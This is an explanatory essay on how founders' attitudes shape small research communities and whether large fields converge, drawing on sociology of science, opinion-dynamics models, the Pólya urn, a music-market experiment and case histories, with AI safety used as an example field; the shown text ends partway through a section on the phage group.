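# How Founders Shape Small Research Communities, and Why Large Ones Grow Alike in Their Views

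## What the claim says, and how research communities grow

A research community is the set of people who work on one group of problems and who read, train and judge one another. Many such communities begin with a handful of members and, if the problems prove fruitful, grow to hundreds or thousands. One claim about this growth is that founders' attitudes largely decide what a small community studies and believes, and that as the community grows, individual quirks count for less and opinion settles on a simpler view that most members share. Both parts of the claim are relevant to young fields such as AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, which grew from a few people to a large community within about twenty-five years.

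For the first part of the claim, suppose three zoologists who all happen to have trained with physicists begin to study how a certain seabird finds its way home. They will probably look for a magnetic sense before a sense of smell. Their first students will learn to build magnetic coils, and for a decade research on seabird navigation will be about magnetism, though nothing about the birds required that. For the second part, suppose three hundred people study the same bird. Some favour magnetism, some smell, and a few the stars. No one person's preference changes the field's overall view very much, and the textbook ends up with a couple of plain sentences that nearly everyone can accept.

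A founder is one of the few people whose work, recruits or institutions started a field. Someone who opens a new institute in an existing field is not a founder. An attitude is a researcher's prior leaning about which problems matter, which methods are respectable and which answers are plausible. The zoologists' leaning toward magnetism is an attitude because they had it before they had any data on the bird.

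### Three meanings of "uniform"

The second part of the claim says, in effect, that large communities are more uniform than small ones, but "uniform" can mean three things. It can mean agreement within a community. It can also mean similarity between communities, where separate communities of the same size arrive at the same view, so that an outsider could predict the outcome. Or it can mean concentration of attention, where a small set of works or topics receives most of the citations and effort.

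Members of a research community can agree with each other even when different communities disagree. Suppose ten groups of three people each study the same disease in isolation. The members of each group agree on what causes the disease, but every group has settled on a different cause.

Ten communities that have grown to three hundred members might each have 180 who blame a virus and 120 who blame a toxin. Two members picked at random from one community would agree only about 52% of the time, far less often than in the groups of three. But the ten communities are more alike than the groups of three were, because the majority blames the virus in all of them, and anyone who had seen nine could guess the majority view in the tenth.

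Attention can go its own way as well. All three hundred members of one community might cite the same paper on the virus, 180 to build on it and 120 to attack it. Attention could hardly be more concentrated, and opinion is still split. (This is a reason for care with citation counts, which are the easiest evidence to collect on large fields.)

The claim about founders depends mostly on how similar communities are to one another. If all ten groups of three would have reached the same answer whoever started them, then the founders' quirks did not affect that answer, however well each group agrees internally. But each field has only one history, and nobody can restart molecular biology, for example, with different people to see what changes.

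### Invisible colleges

Most of the sociological work on how scientific fields grow dates from the 1960s and 1970s. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, argued in 1963 that the growth of science had left researchers with more papers than anyone could follow, and that they coped by forming informal groups. He called these groups invisible colleges, a term he took from the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle, according to the foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*. In Harvey's account of the idea in *Social Research Glossary* (2012), members send each other drafts well before publication and travel a circuit of research centres and summer schools, so that within a few years everyone of any standing has worked with everyone else. They also give one another status, and are more loyal to the group than to the institution that pays them.

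Price put the upper limit of such a group at around a hundred people, the most that personal relationships can handle. Such a limit is plausible because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Three people form 3 pairs, a hundred form 4,950 and a thousand form 499,500. A member can just about know ninety-nine colleagues, but in a group of a thousand, most of what a member knows about the others has to come from print or hearsay.

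The exact number is less trustworthy than the reasoning. In *Question*, a message to a mailing list, Morris (2004) noted that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn had also given a figure of about a hundred, and that Price seemed to think a group past that size would split into smaller ones. Morris asked whether any study supported this. If Price was right about the splitting, it is a problem for the claim, because a "large community" of ten thousand might be a hundred small ones, each with its own founders and quirks. Whether such a field counts as uniform would then depend on whether one looks at the whole field or at the small communities within it.

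The sociologist Diana Crane tested Price's idea empirically. Few American sociologists were interested in science at the time, she later recalled in *How Scientists Communicate* (Crane, 1989). For her 1972 book *Invisible Colleges*, she used publication records and questionnaires to trace relationships among 102 authors in mathematics and among 221 in rural sociology. She found groups of collaborators within each area, and a few very productive scientists who connected the groups to one another and to other areas. A few people in each area did much of the recruiting and influencing. This, she wrote, "may suggest" that agreement on an area's basic approach "may emerge from a small group", which then passes it on to many others.

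That is close to the first half of the claim, but it uses "may" twice, and the caution is warranted. Crane showed that some people are at the centre of the network, but it doesn't follow that the view they passed on was peculiar to them. They could equally have been the quickest to accept what the evidence supported.

Crane also argued that where researchers talk to one another, knowledge in a field follows a logistic curve, with a slow start, a period of roughly exponential growth, and then a levelling off. Where they don't, growth is closer to a straight line. Harvey objects that this reasoning can be circular, with invisible colleges used to explain rapid growth and rapid growth taken as evidence that an invisible college exists. He adds that neither Price nor Crane explains how a college enforces its norms, which is roughly what one would need to know to judge how far a founder's attitude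 reaches.

Crane distinguishes between invisible colleges and schools. In her account, the leaders of an invisible college are open to other fields and bring in ideas from them. Followers in a school accept a leader's system uncritically, resist outside influence and may start their own journal, which lets them avoid referees from other areas. Founders can be powerful in either setting, but their mistakes are much less likely to be corrected in a school.

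### From scattered workers to a specialty

In *The development of a scientific specialty*, Mullins (1972) divided the growth of a field into stages, using the case of the phage group, the biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. A year later he applied the same stages to American sociology. The end point is the specialty, which Morris and van der Veer Martens define as "a self-organized network of researchers" who tend to share topics, conferences and journals and to cite each other (quoted in *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications*, 2019). Unlike the members of an invisible college, they needn't be in frequent informal contact.

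The table follows Harvey's account of Mullins's model, except that the shared journals in the last row come from Morris and van der Veer Martens.

| Stage | People | Who recruits | Who judges the work | Where results appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered workers | Two or more established scientists, perhaps not in contact | Nobody; no groups of students form | No common circle | Scattered through a loosely organised literature |
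| Network | Pairs and triads in regular contact | Members recruit one another, then take on students | Colleagues, mostly in conversation | Papers by small groups, and later a programme statement |
| Cluster | Three or more PhDs plus graduate students, at one or a few institutions | The key figures, who attract students | The same close circle, with fewer outside contacts | Papers with several authors, many of them students |
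| Specialty | No figure | Institutions, through regular training and defined posts | Members who share rules for an acceptable solution | Journals that the members have in common |

The groups in the early rows are tiny. Three people with doctorates and a few students are enough to make a cluster, so one person's taste has a large influence on the whole group. Teachers can have even more influence because, as Mullins observed, only a few scientists in any field ever have graduate students, and those few usually do most of the research. A handful of teachers can therefore be responsible for most of a young field's papers.

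By the specialty stage the students have jobs elsewhere, and people enter the field through posts and degree programmes that no founder controls alone. Harvey calls the loss of community spirit the penalty for success. The philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz, quoted in *In That Dawn* (2016), described a similar change in science at large. He said that communities have grown too large for their members to all know one another, and that the old informal rewards and sanctions no longer work. A founder's cutting remark over dinner can end a line of research in a group of eight, but most people in a field of eight thousand will never hear of it.

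Mullins also wrote that members of a specialty may agree on what general work the field should do while differing over the details. This resembles the "simpler, shared view" in the second half of the claim, but he offered it as a description and did not measure how much members agreed or differed.

The model is awkward to use in support of founders, because Mullins held that individual personalities aren't needed to explain how a group moves from one stage to the next, even though he listed leadership and luck among the conditions that help a cluster form. Harvey thinks Mullins misread his own evidence, in which a few phage researchers planned and recruited deliberately. Mullins also pointed out that the same training can produce very different people. Talcott Parsons's department at Harvard in the early 1950s produced both Robert Bellah, who worked in Parsons's own tradition, and Harold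 Garfinkel, who founded a rival one.

Mullins also identified his groups after the fact, and Harvey complains that the scheme is flexible enough to fit almost any history. He judges its account of Chicago sociology to be seriously inaccurate. By Mullins's own reckoning, most groups fail and leave no mark on science. Readers should therefore be wary of drawing lessons about founders from histories of successful fields, which leave out the equally strong-minded founders of fields that died. More than thirty years after Mullins's paper, Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, still found many case studies but few general theories of how such groups arise.

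### Size, output and age

A field that has gained people has usually also grown older and published more papers. Each of these changes could make opinion converge for its own reason. With more people, each person's leaning is a smaller part of the whole. With more papers, nobody can read them all, which may push everyone towards the same famous few. Over time, evidence accumulates and the founders retire or die. An old, large field with a settled view is consistent with all three explanations.

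Comparing fields helps a little, because the three quantities don't always change together. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) counted authors and publications in nine fields. Their string theory data cover 1974 to 2005 and include 25,022 authors and 9,766 publications. Carbon nanotube research had a sixth as many authors but more publications (13,500) in a shorter period, from 1992 to 2011. Nanotechnology reached 333,990 authors in twenty years, while research on scrapie and prions, the infectious proteins that cause some brain diseases, had 14,620 after forty-five.

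Bettencourt and Kaiser track a field's development by its number of authors rather than by calendar time, because growth that is irregular from year to year becomes a smooth curve when plotted against the number of authors. The number of co-authorship links grows roughly as N^α, where N is the number of authors and α lies between 1.05 and 1.38 for most of the fields they have studied. The one exception in their earlier work was cold fusion, with an α of about 1. When α is above 1, the average author gains collaborators as the field grows, but slowly. In nanotechnology α is 1.36, so a tenfold increase in authors multiplies the average number of collaborators by 10^0.36, or about 2.3. An average author's collaborators then make up a share of the field less than a quarter as large as before.

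They also looked for the point at which most of a field's authors become linked through chains of joint papers. It came at 18 authors in research on H5N1 influenza and at 6,285 in sustainability science, with the other seven fields in between. So fields don't become connected at any fixed size, and any rule that founders matter up to a particular number of people looks doubtful. Joint papers don't measure shared opinion, though, because co-authors can disagree and people who have never met can hold the same view.

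Bettencourt and Kaiser read the joining-up as a sign that authors have come to share questions, concepts and methods, without which they couldn't collaborate widely. If that's right, agreement may partly cause growth as well as result from it. A field whose members can't agree on what they are doing may stay small, so large fields would look more uniform than small ones even if growth never changed anyone's mind.

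We therefore need evidence on two questions. The first is whether size itself causes large communities to agree, or whether the pattern is due to their age, the volume of papers, or the fact that quarrelsome fields don't grow. The second is whether a large field's shared view is a better one. The ten communities of three hundred might all blame a virus because it causes the disease, or because they all used the same faulty test.

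## How a few people's attitudes become a small community's view

A founder's attitude can become a community's view even if the founder never persuades anyone. Suppose 30% of the people who might take up a new subject lean a certain way, as the zoologists leaned toward magnetism. If communities form from random members of this pool and nobody changes their mind, the minority attitude will still have a majority in some of them, just because of who joined.

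### Who happens to join

In a community of five, a majority is three, four or five people. The chance that exactly k out of n random entrants hold the attitude is

C(n, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking k people out of n. There are ten ways of picking three people out of five, so the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.027 × 0.49, or 13.2%. The chance of exactly four is 2.8%, and of all five 0.2%. Together that makes about 16%, so roughly one community in six would have a majority for a view that most potential members don't hold. The same sum for other sizes gives the figures below.

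| Random entrants | Chance that the 30% attitude has a majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 51 | 0.14% |
| 501 | Less than 1 in 10^20 |

The chance falls this fast because larger samples tend to match the pool they come from more closely. Among five entrants, the share with the attitude typically differs from the pool's 30% by about 20 percentage points. A majority means at least 60%, a difference of 30 points, which is only one and a half times the typical difference. Among 501 entrants, the typical difference is about 2 points, and a majority would require a difference of about 20 points, ten times as large.

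If ten separate communities have five members each, the chance that the more common view has the majority in all ten is only 17%. With 501 members each, it is practically certain. So sampling alone makes large communities hold similar views and makes a small community's view depend on who founded it.

However, sampling does not make members of larger communities agree with each other more. Two random members share a view with probability 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%, and on average this is the same for five members as for 501. If people in large communities really do agree more, there must be another cause.

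Entry is also unlikely to be random. In the early stages that Mullins described, members recruit one another and then take on students, and people tend to recruit those they get along with. In the extreme case, the first member lets in only people who share his attitude. The chance that every member holds the attitude in question is then 30%, whether the community has five members or five hundred.

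### Do researchers differ enough for this to matter?

Sampling matters only if the people who might enter a field differ in their leanings. *Differences in psychologists’ cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides* (Sulik, Rim and colleagues) surveyed 7,973 researchers in psychology and neighbouring disciplines. Respondents gave their positions, on a scale from 0 to 100, on 16 disputed themes, such as whether human behaviour is basically rational self-interest and whether personality is stable over a lifetime. They also completed questionnaires measuring cognitive traits, including tolerance of ambiguity, which is roughly how comfortable a person is without clear-cut answers.

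Every theme had some respondents at both extremes. Even on rational self-interest, which most respondents rejected, answers averaged 27.7 with a standard deviation of 24.3. With that much spread, the average answer of five randomly chosen psychologists would typically differ from the whole sample's average by about 11 points, compared with about 1 point for 500 psychologists. Chance could therefore give a small group of founders a noticeably unusual outlook.

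The cognitive traits explain only a little of this spread. The correlations between traits and themes that passed the researchers' significance test ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 in size. The largest was between tolerance of ambiguity and rational self-interest. On that theme, a psychologist one standard deviation more tolerant of ambiguity than average would answer about 4 points lower on the 100-point scale, which is small compared with the 11 points that chance alone produces in a group of five.

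When Sulik and colleagues compared pairs of respondents, those with similar traits tended to take similar positions, even after the researchers controlled for research area, methods and topics. This suggests that the traits do more than sort people into subfields that then shape their views. The effect was about half as large as that of using similar methods, and close to that of working in a similar area. Similar traits had almost no effect on what people cited, with a coefficient of 0.003, compared with 0.299 for similar research areas.

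Only about 3% of the 278,692 email addresses surveyed produced a completed response, and respondents published more than non-respondents did. The traits are self-reported, and a respondent may have become more tolerant of ambiguity after years in a field that rewards it. Psychology is also unusually divided, and the researchers expect similar patterns in other disciplines but haven't tested this. The survey is decent evidence that entrants bring different leanings with them, but weak evidence about where those leanings come from.

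### When everyone listens to the founder

The discussion so far has assumed that people don't talk to each other. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of what happens when they do. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, used it to work out when a large group arrives at an accurate view.

Each person starts with an opinion in the form of a number, such as the probability that the seabird finds its way by magnetism. In every round, each person replaces that number with a weighted average of the opinions that people held in the round before, which may include their own:

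p_i(t) = T_i1 × p_1(t − 1) + … + T_in × p_n(t − 1)

Here p_i(t) is person i's opinion after round t, and T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change. If everyone hears from everyone else, at least indirectly, and opinions don't swap back and forth forever, all the opinions converge on a single number.

That number is a weighted average of the opinions people started with. A member's influence weight is the share of the average that comes from their starting opinion. It is the sum of contributions from everyone who listens to that member, where each listener contributes their own influence weight multiplied by the weight they give the member. A member therefore gains more influence from the trust of influential people than from the trust of people nobody listens to.

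Consider a founder who gives 0.8 of the weight to his own opinion and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over his followers. Each follower gives 0.5 to the founder and 0.5 to his own opinion. If s is the founder's influence, the followers together have 1 − s, and

s = 0.8s + 0.5(1 − s)

which gives 0.7s = 0.5, so s = 5/7, or about 71%. The number of followers isn't in the equation. With 2 followers, each has 1/7 of the influence, and with 2,000 each has 1/7,000, but the founder has 5/7 in both cases.

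Suppose the founder starts out certain that magnetism plays a role (1) and all his followers start out certain that it doesn't (0). After one round he is at 0.8 and they are at 0.5. After two rounds he is at 0.74 and they are at 0.65, and after three he is at 0.72 and they are at 0.70. He and they both settle at 0.71, so one person's belief has led 2,000 people who began by rejecting magnetism to think it fairly likely.

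If everyone in a community gives every member's opinion equal weight, the community agrees after one round on the average of its members' initial opinions. In a community of n people, the founder's influence is then 1/n, which is a third in a group of three and about 0.05% in a group of 2,001.

Newcomers can start listening to one another without reducing a founder's influence. If the followers in the example stopped trusting their own opinions and gave the spare 0.5 to each other instead, the founder would still have 5/7 of the influence, because the equation would be the same. His influence falls only if the weight newcomers give him falls relative to the weight he gives them. Growth therefore dilutes his influence only if newcomers turn to other people *instead of* him. Even then, a stubborn founder can stay influential in a field that gives him little direct attention. If each follower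 gave him only 0.05, but he gave all of them together only 0.02, his influence would be 0.05/(0.05 + 0.02), which is 5/7 again.

### When a large group becomes wise

Golub and Jackson call a growing community "wise" if its final view converges to the truth as members are added. They assume that each person's initial view is the truth plus an error, and that these errors are independent and zero on average. They prove that the community is wise if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero. When no one has much influence, the errors cancel out. But if a founder keeps a weight of 5/7 as the community grows, 5/7 of his error remains in the final view.

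The same applies to a small group of founders, so a field can take most of its view from a few people even when no individual dominates. If five founders each give 0.2 of their weight to people outside the five, and each follower gives the five a total of 0.5, the five together have 5/7 of the influence.

The direct attention a person receives can also be a poor guide to their influence. One of Golub and Jackson's examples is a line of people in which each person gives a weight of 0.8 to the person ahead and 0.2 to the person behind. The person at the front gives the 0.8 to himself. In a long line, he has about three quarters of the influence, even though only one other person listens to him directly.

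Conversation is less dangerous than this because it goes both ways. If all ties are mutual and people divide their attention equally among their contacts, a person's influence is his number of contacts divided by the sum of everyone's contacts. Suppose a founder knows a hundred people, which was Price's limit for personal relationships, in a community of 2,000 whose other members know twenty each. His influence is about 0.25%. If he knew everybody, it would be just under 5%, and it would stay near 5% as the community grew, unless the others made more contacts too. But many people read a founder's papers without the founder reading theirs, so a research community probably lies between this case and that of the stubborn founder with his followers.

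One reason not to take the model literally is that real researchers can stop trusting someone who keeps getting things wrong, whereas DeGroot's weights are fixed. Golub and Jackson suggest that a community could learn quite well if most people came to ignore stubborn groups. Their result also depends on independent errors that average to zero. If all three hundred researchers in one of the earlier disease examples use the same faulty test, listening to everyone equally will still lead them to the wrong answer.

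DeGroot's model also assumes, unrealistically, that everyone has an opinion at the start. Most people who enter a new field have never thought about its questions, so the model understates founders' influence. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues extended the model to groups in which only some people begin with information. They found that a person's influence is roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear of the matter through that person. If one of five founders introduces 600 of a field's 1,000 newcomers to its main problem, that founder should have about 60% of the influence. A founder who writes the book that everyone reads first could gain influence as the field grows.

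The order in which people arrive also matters. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) models people who act one after another and learn naively from those who acted before them. In this model, the earliest people have too much influence on the eventual consensus. A field grows in much the same way, since its members join at different times and form some of their opinions after they arrive.

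### Copying by chance

Averaging produces compromises, but researchers often have to pick a side. The voter model, which the review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) traces to the mathematicians Holley and Liggett in 1975, is simpler and has only two opinions. At each step, a random person copies the opinion of another random person, without looking at any evidence. In a group of n people, n steps make a round, so each person reconsiders about once per round.

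*Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (2025) points out that a finite group in which everyone is connected always becomes unanimous eventually. The numbers on each side drift at random as people copy one another, and once one side reaches zero, nobody is left to copy that opinion from. According to *Consensus time in a voter model with concealed and publicly expressed opinions* (2018), the chance that an opinion wins equals the share of people who held it at the start. So a founder whose opinion nobody else shares has a 1 in 5 chance of converting a group of five, but a 1 in 500 chance in a group of 500.

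This again depends on who listens to whom. *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs* covers the case of a star, in which everyone else can copy only the person in the centre. If a founder in the centre holds one opinion and everyone else holds the other, each opinion wins half the time, whether the founder has one opponent or 2,000.

Size has a large effect on how long all this takes. When everyone can copy everyone, and a share x of the group starts with one of the opinions, the average number of rounds until the group agrees is

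−n × [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

as *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (2017) derives. For an evenly split group this is n × ln 2, or about 0.69n. A group of 500 would need about 346 rounds. For a group of five the formula gives 3.5, but it is an approximation for large groups, and an exact count for five people split three to two gives 2.3. Large groups are slow because each step changes at most one person's mind, and near an even split the next change is as likely to undo the last one as to add to it.

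If people reconsider their position about once a year and change it only by chance copying, five people will agree within a few years on average, but five hundred will need more than three centuries. AI safety is only about twenty-five years old, so its large communities would still disagree. This is a problem for the claim that large communities converge on a shared view, unless something besides chance copying also shapes their views.

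If 30% of each community's members start with the minority opinion, that opinion eventually wins in about 30% of communities, whatever their size, so even waiting three centuries wouldn't make large communities resemble one another. Before one opinion wins, large communities are similar only in that they are all still split about 30 to 70. Quick agreement in a small group also doesn't suggest that the group is right. Golub and Jackson found no necessary connection in DeGroot's model between how quickly people agree and how accurate they are. For example, people who all listen to one person agree at once on whatever that person thinks.

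The delay in large groups depends on the copying rule. In *Ordering dynamics of nonlinear voter models* (2023), an opinion's pull can grow faster than its share of the group, so a small majority attracts more than its share of converts. An evenly split group then needs only about 2 ln n rounds to agree, or around 12 for 500 people. That is still longer than a group of five would take, but at one round a year, 12 years is a plausible time for a field to reach agreement. Large communities could therefore agree within a working lifetime if their members favour popular views because they are popular, or if the evidence pushes everyone in one direction. These two explanations have very different implications for whether the shared view is any good.

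### One gate or many

Founders can also shape a community by deciding who gets into it and what it publishes or funds. *The median researcher problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong mainly about the influence of average researchers, claims that a small community of unusually capable people can fairly easily outperform a whole field because it is better at selecting ideas. One argument for this is that a few leaders can more easily act on their own goals and values when there are fewer people. They can turn away an applicant whose work they think is bad, even if it would bring in money or citations. In a large field, thousands of people influence the incentives, and no one can set them on purpose.

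But large fields also choose their own members and set their own standards. Social psychologists, for example, make most of the decisions about what counts as good social psychology, through hiring, peer review and advice to funders. If a community of a thousand and a field of a hundred thousand both govern themselves collectively, it isn't obvious why the smaller one should choose better. The argument is most convincing when the community is so small that one person decides who gets in. But large fields contain many people with that power, since the head of a laboratory can choose its members.

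What changes with size, I would suggest on the arithmetic alone, is whether the gatekeepers' biases cancel.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants hold an attitude that the gatekeeper shares, and he admits 30% of the applicants who agree with him and 10% of the rest. He therefore admits 90 people with the attitude and 70 without it, so a 30% minority of applicants becomes a 56% majority of those admitted. A gatekeeper with the opposite leaning and the same bias would admit 30 people with the attitude and 210 without it, so 12.5% of those admitted would hold it.

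Now suppose a field has a hundred such gates, each with its own pool of 1,000 applicants, and that 30 of the gatekeepers hold the attitude and 70 don't. Every gatekeeper is as biased as before, but about 22% of the people admitted hold the attitude, which is fairly close to the 30% of applicants who do. Another field with a hundred gates would come out much the same, whereas a field with one gate would end up at 56% or 12.5%, depending on whether its gatekeeper held the attitude. The biases offset each other like this only if the gatekeepers choose independently. If they all trained under one person or rely on one funder, the field may end up as skewed as one with a single gate.

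Laboratory heads may be less independent than they look. In the discussion of *The median researcher problem*, one reader suggested that they matter more than average researchers, because a leader who discourages bad practices should get a laboratory with good ones. Another replied that leaders who feel responsible for their staff may be under even more pressure to pursue whatever wins grants. In that case, leaders would pass on the funder's preferences as well as their own.

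AI safety has grown, but a few people still control some of the ways into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. The largest of the donors it discusses, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. To join the AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish, a person needs the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

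It is harder to establish whether these gates have changed what people study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network) to the attitudes of leaders at the AI company Anthropic and of associated grantmakers. But Hendrycks thinks this research is misguided, and many people may have taken it up because they found it promising. One would have to look at the applications that the funders turned down to tell these explanations apart.

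## How founders' choices are passed on to later researchers

Founders' leanings can persist after newcomers outnumber them, and even after they retire, because newcomers have to learn from whoever is already in the field. If seven of the ten supervisors who study how seabirds find their way home build magnetic coils, a new student will probably end up building them too, and a few years later will be teaching other students to do it.

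### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of this process is the Pólya urn. An urn holds 7 red balls and 3 blue ones. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. The balls represent researchers in a field, and the colours represent their camps. Each newcomer joins a camp with probability equal to that camp's current share of the field, and never leaves.

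Suppose seven of a field's ten founders favour magnetism and three favour smell. The first newcomer has a 70% chance of joining the magnetism camp. If he does, its share rises to 8/11, or 73%. Otherwise it falls to 7/11, or 64%. Either way, the next newcomer faces slightly different odds. After enough newcomers the share hardly moves any more, but where it settles differs from one run to the next. Over many runs, the long-run share averages the founders' own share, p, with a standard deviation of

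√[p(1 − p) / (n + 1)]

where n is the number of founders. For 7 against 3 this is √(0.21/11), or 0.14. For 70 against 30 it is √(0.21/101), or 0.05.

| Founders in each camp | Average long-run share of the larger camp | Standard deviation | Range containing 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 70% | 14 points | 40% to 93% |
| 70 and 30 | 70% | 5 points | 61% to 79% |
| 700 and 300 | 70% | 1 point | 67% to 73% |

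If a field starts with 3 people in the smell camp and 7 against them, the smell camp has a 9% chance of ending up with the majority. If it starts with 30 against 70, the chance is about 1 in 40,000. If it starts with just one person on each side, each side's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

Chance matters most at the beginning. The first newcomer's choice makes a 9-percentage-point difference to the magnetism camp's share, but the same choice in a field of a thousand makes a difference of 0.1 points. When a field has grown from n founders to N members, a fraction 1 − n/N of the eventual variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the camp's share has built up. A field that starts with ten people has half of this variance when it reaches twenty members and 90% when it reaches a hundred, so the next 9,900 people affect the outcome less than the first ten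 newcomers did.

The choice of each founder also shifts the average long-run share by ten percentage points, even after the field has grown to ten thousand members. If one of the seven had favoured smell instead, the ten founders would have split 6 to 4, and the average long-run share would have been 60% rather than 70%.

In the urn, growth alone doesn't necessarily make communities alike. Newcomers take their leanings from the people already there, so two fields that started differently can stay different at any size. The communities of 501 random entrants resembled one another because all the entrants brought their leanings from outside. How predictable a field is depends on how many people it had when the copying began.

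Real newcomers don't always copy. Suppose one in ten makes up his own mind, and 30% of those choose magnetism. The magnetism camp's share will then drift towards 30%, whatever the founders thought. But the gap between its expected share and 30% shrinks only as (n/N)^e, where e is the fraction of newcomers who decide for themselves. When the field has grown from n = 10 people to N = 10,000, the gap has fallen from 40 points to about 20, so the expected share is still around 50%. If half of the newcomers made up their own minds, the expected share would be about 31%. The founders' leaning can therefore survive thousandfold growth, but only if most newcomers copy.

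### An experiment with songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment with pop songs that was similar to rerunning history, which nobody can do for a research field. The sociologists built a website where 14,341 people, most of them young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

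The site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else went into one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top.

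The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song gets them all. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. For comparison, they randomly split the independent group in half a thousand times and measured the difference between the halves, which could only be due to chance.

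In both experiments, the songs' shares were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and they varied more between worlds than between the random halves. Both differences were larger in the second experiment. Quality, which Salganik and colleagues measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still had some effect. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

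Two worlds with the same songs and the same kind of listeners could have different hits, though someone who saw only one world could easily have concluded that its hits were simply better songs. Seeing what other people had chosen concentrated listeners' attention on fewer songs within each world and made the worlds less alike. Similarly, if everyone in a field reads the same few papers, they may have come close to reading different ones.

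The comparisons within each experiment are strong evidence because the site assigned people to groups at random. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker. The second experiment changed more than the visibility of popularity, since people tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list. Its participants were also 74% female, compared with 36% in the first.

In the first experiment, participants in the eight worlds made 6,626 downloads, or about 17 per song in each world, so a few lucky early downloads could put a song well ahead. Inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable by the end, much as shares settle in the urn. However, all the worlds were about the same size, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a community gets larger.

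Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, repeated the experiment with 2,930 mostly older participants and found similar results. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes another version, in which 12,207 people used a site that falsely showed the songs' popularity in reverse order. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs regained their popularity.

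If research works the same way, a method that is much better than its rivals will probably survive a bad start, but when several methods are about equally good, the early leader may stay ahead just because of its early lead. Researchers also have an advantage over the listeners, because they can test a claim about seabirds in a way that nobody can test a taste in songs.

### How fields inherit choices

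Newcomers to a research field pick up the founders' choices by studying under them or their students, using the existing tools and standard problems, learning the field's vocabulary, and applying for the jobs that exist. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), a report for the funder Coefficient Giving on the history of eight young fields, contains several examples. Muehlhauser chose the fields partly because they resembled the young field of research on risks from advanced AI, so they aren't a random sample. He also warns that all his impressions except those of bioethics come from quick reading.

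In bioethics, a vocabulary spread through a textbook. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, so there was no market for textbooks. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics. Their instructors needed a book, and Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* was available. Generations of doctors therefore learned to discuss ethics in terms of autonomy, justice, beneficence (doing good) and nonmaleficence (not doing harm).

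The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thinks the founders of bioethics got their opportunity because the American Medical Association left ethics to each doctor's own judgement from 1903 through the 1970s. In Britain and the Netherlands, medical societies kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence. American medicine's neglect of ethics gave the founders an opening, but they chose the four principles themselves.

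Jobs were more important in law and economics, a field that applies economic reasoning to legal rules. Its main organiser, Henry Manne, set up fellowships for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows took academic posts. He also ran economics courses for judges, which 40% of American federal judges had attended by 1990. Once elite law schools such as Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes in the subject, other schools felt they had to keep up. By then, Manne's choices could affect students who didn't know who he was.

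A book can draw people into a movement for decades. When one of Muehlhauser's colleagues asked roughly forty leaders of the animal welfare movement what had first influenced them to get involved, more than half mentioned *Animal Liberation*, published by the philosopher Peter Singer in 1975. This resembles the model of Banerjee and colleagues, in which influence goes to whoever introduces uninformed people to a subject. However, people may exaggerate the role of a famous book when they look back, and the survey didn't include people who had read it but not become involved.

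### Phage genetics

The phage group, which Mullins used as the case for his stages of growth, began with three people. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy, in 1940. Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist, joined them in 1943. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), Luria later said that he and Delbrück had probably been the only people interested in phage from a molecular point of view.

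Luria and Delbrück's most famous experiment depends on the same effect as the Pólya urn. They wanted to know whether contact with phage makes some bacteria resistant, or whether resistant mutants arise by chance beforehand. If contact were the cause, the number of resistant bacteria would differ between separate cultures only by ordinary sampling error. If mutants arose beforehand, the numbers would vary much more, because a mutant that appeared early in a culture's growth would leave many descendants and a late one only a few. They observed this greater variation, and their 1943 paper helped to found bacterial genetics.

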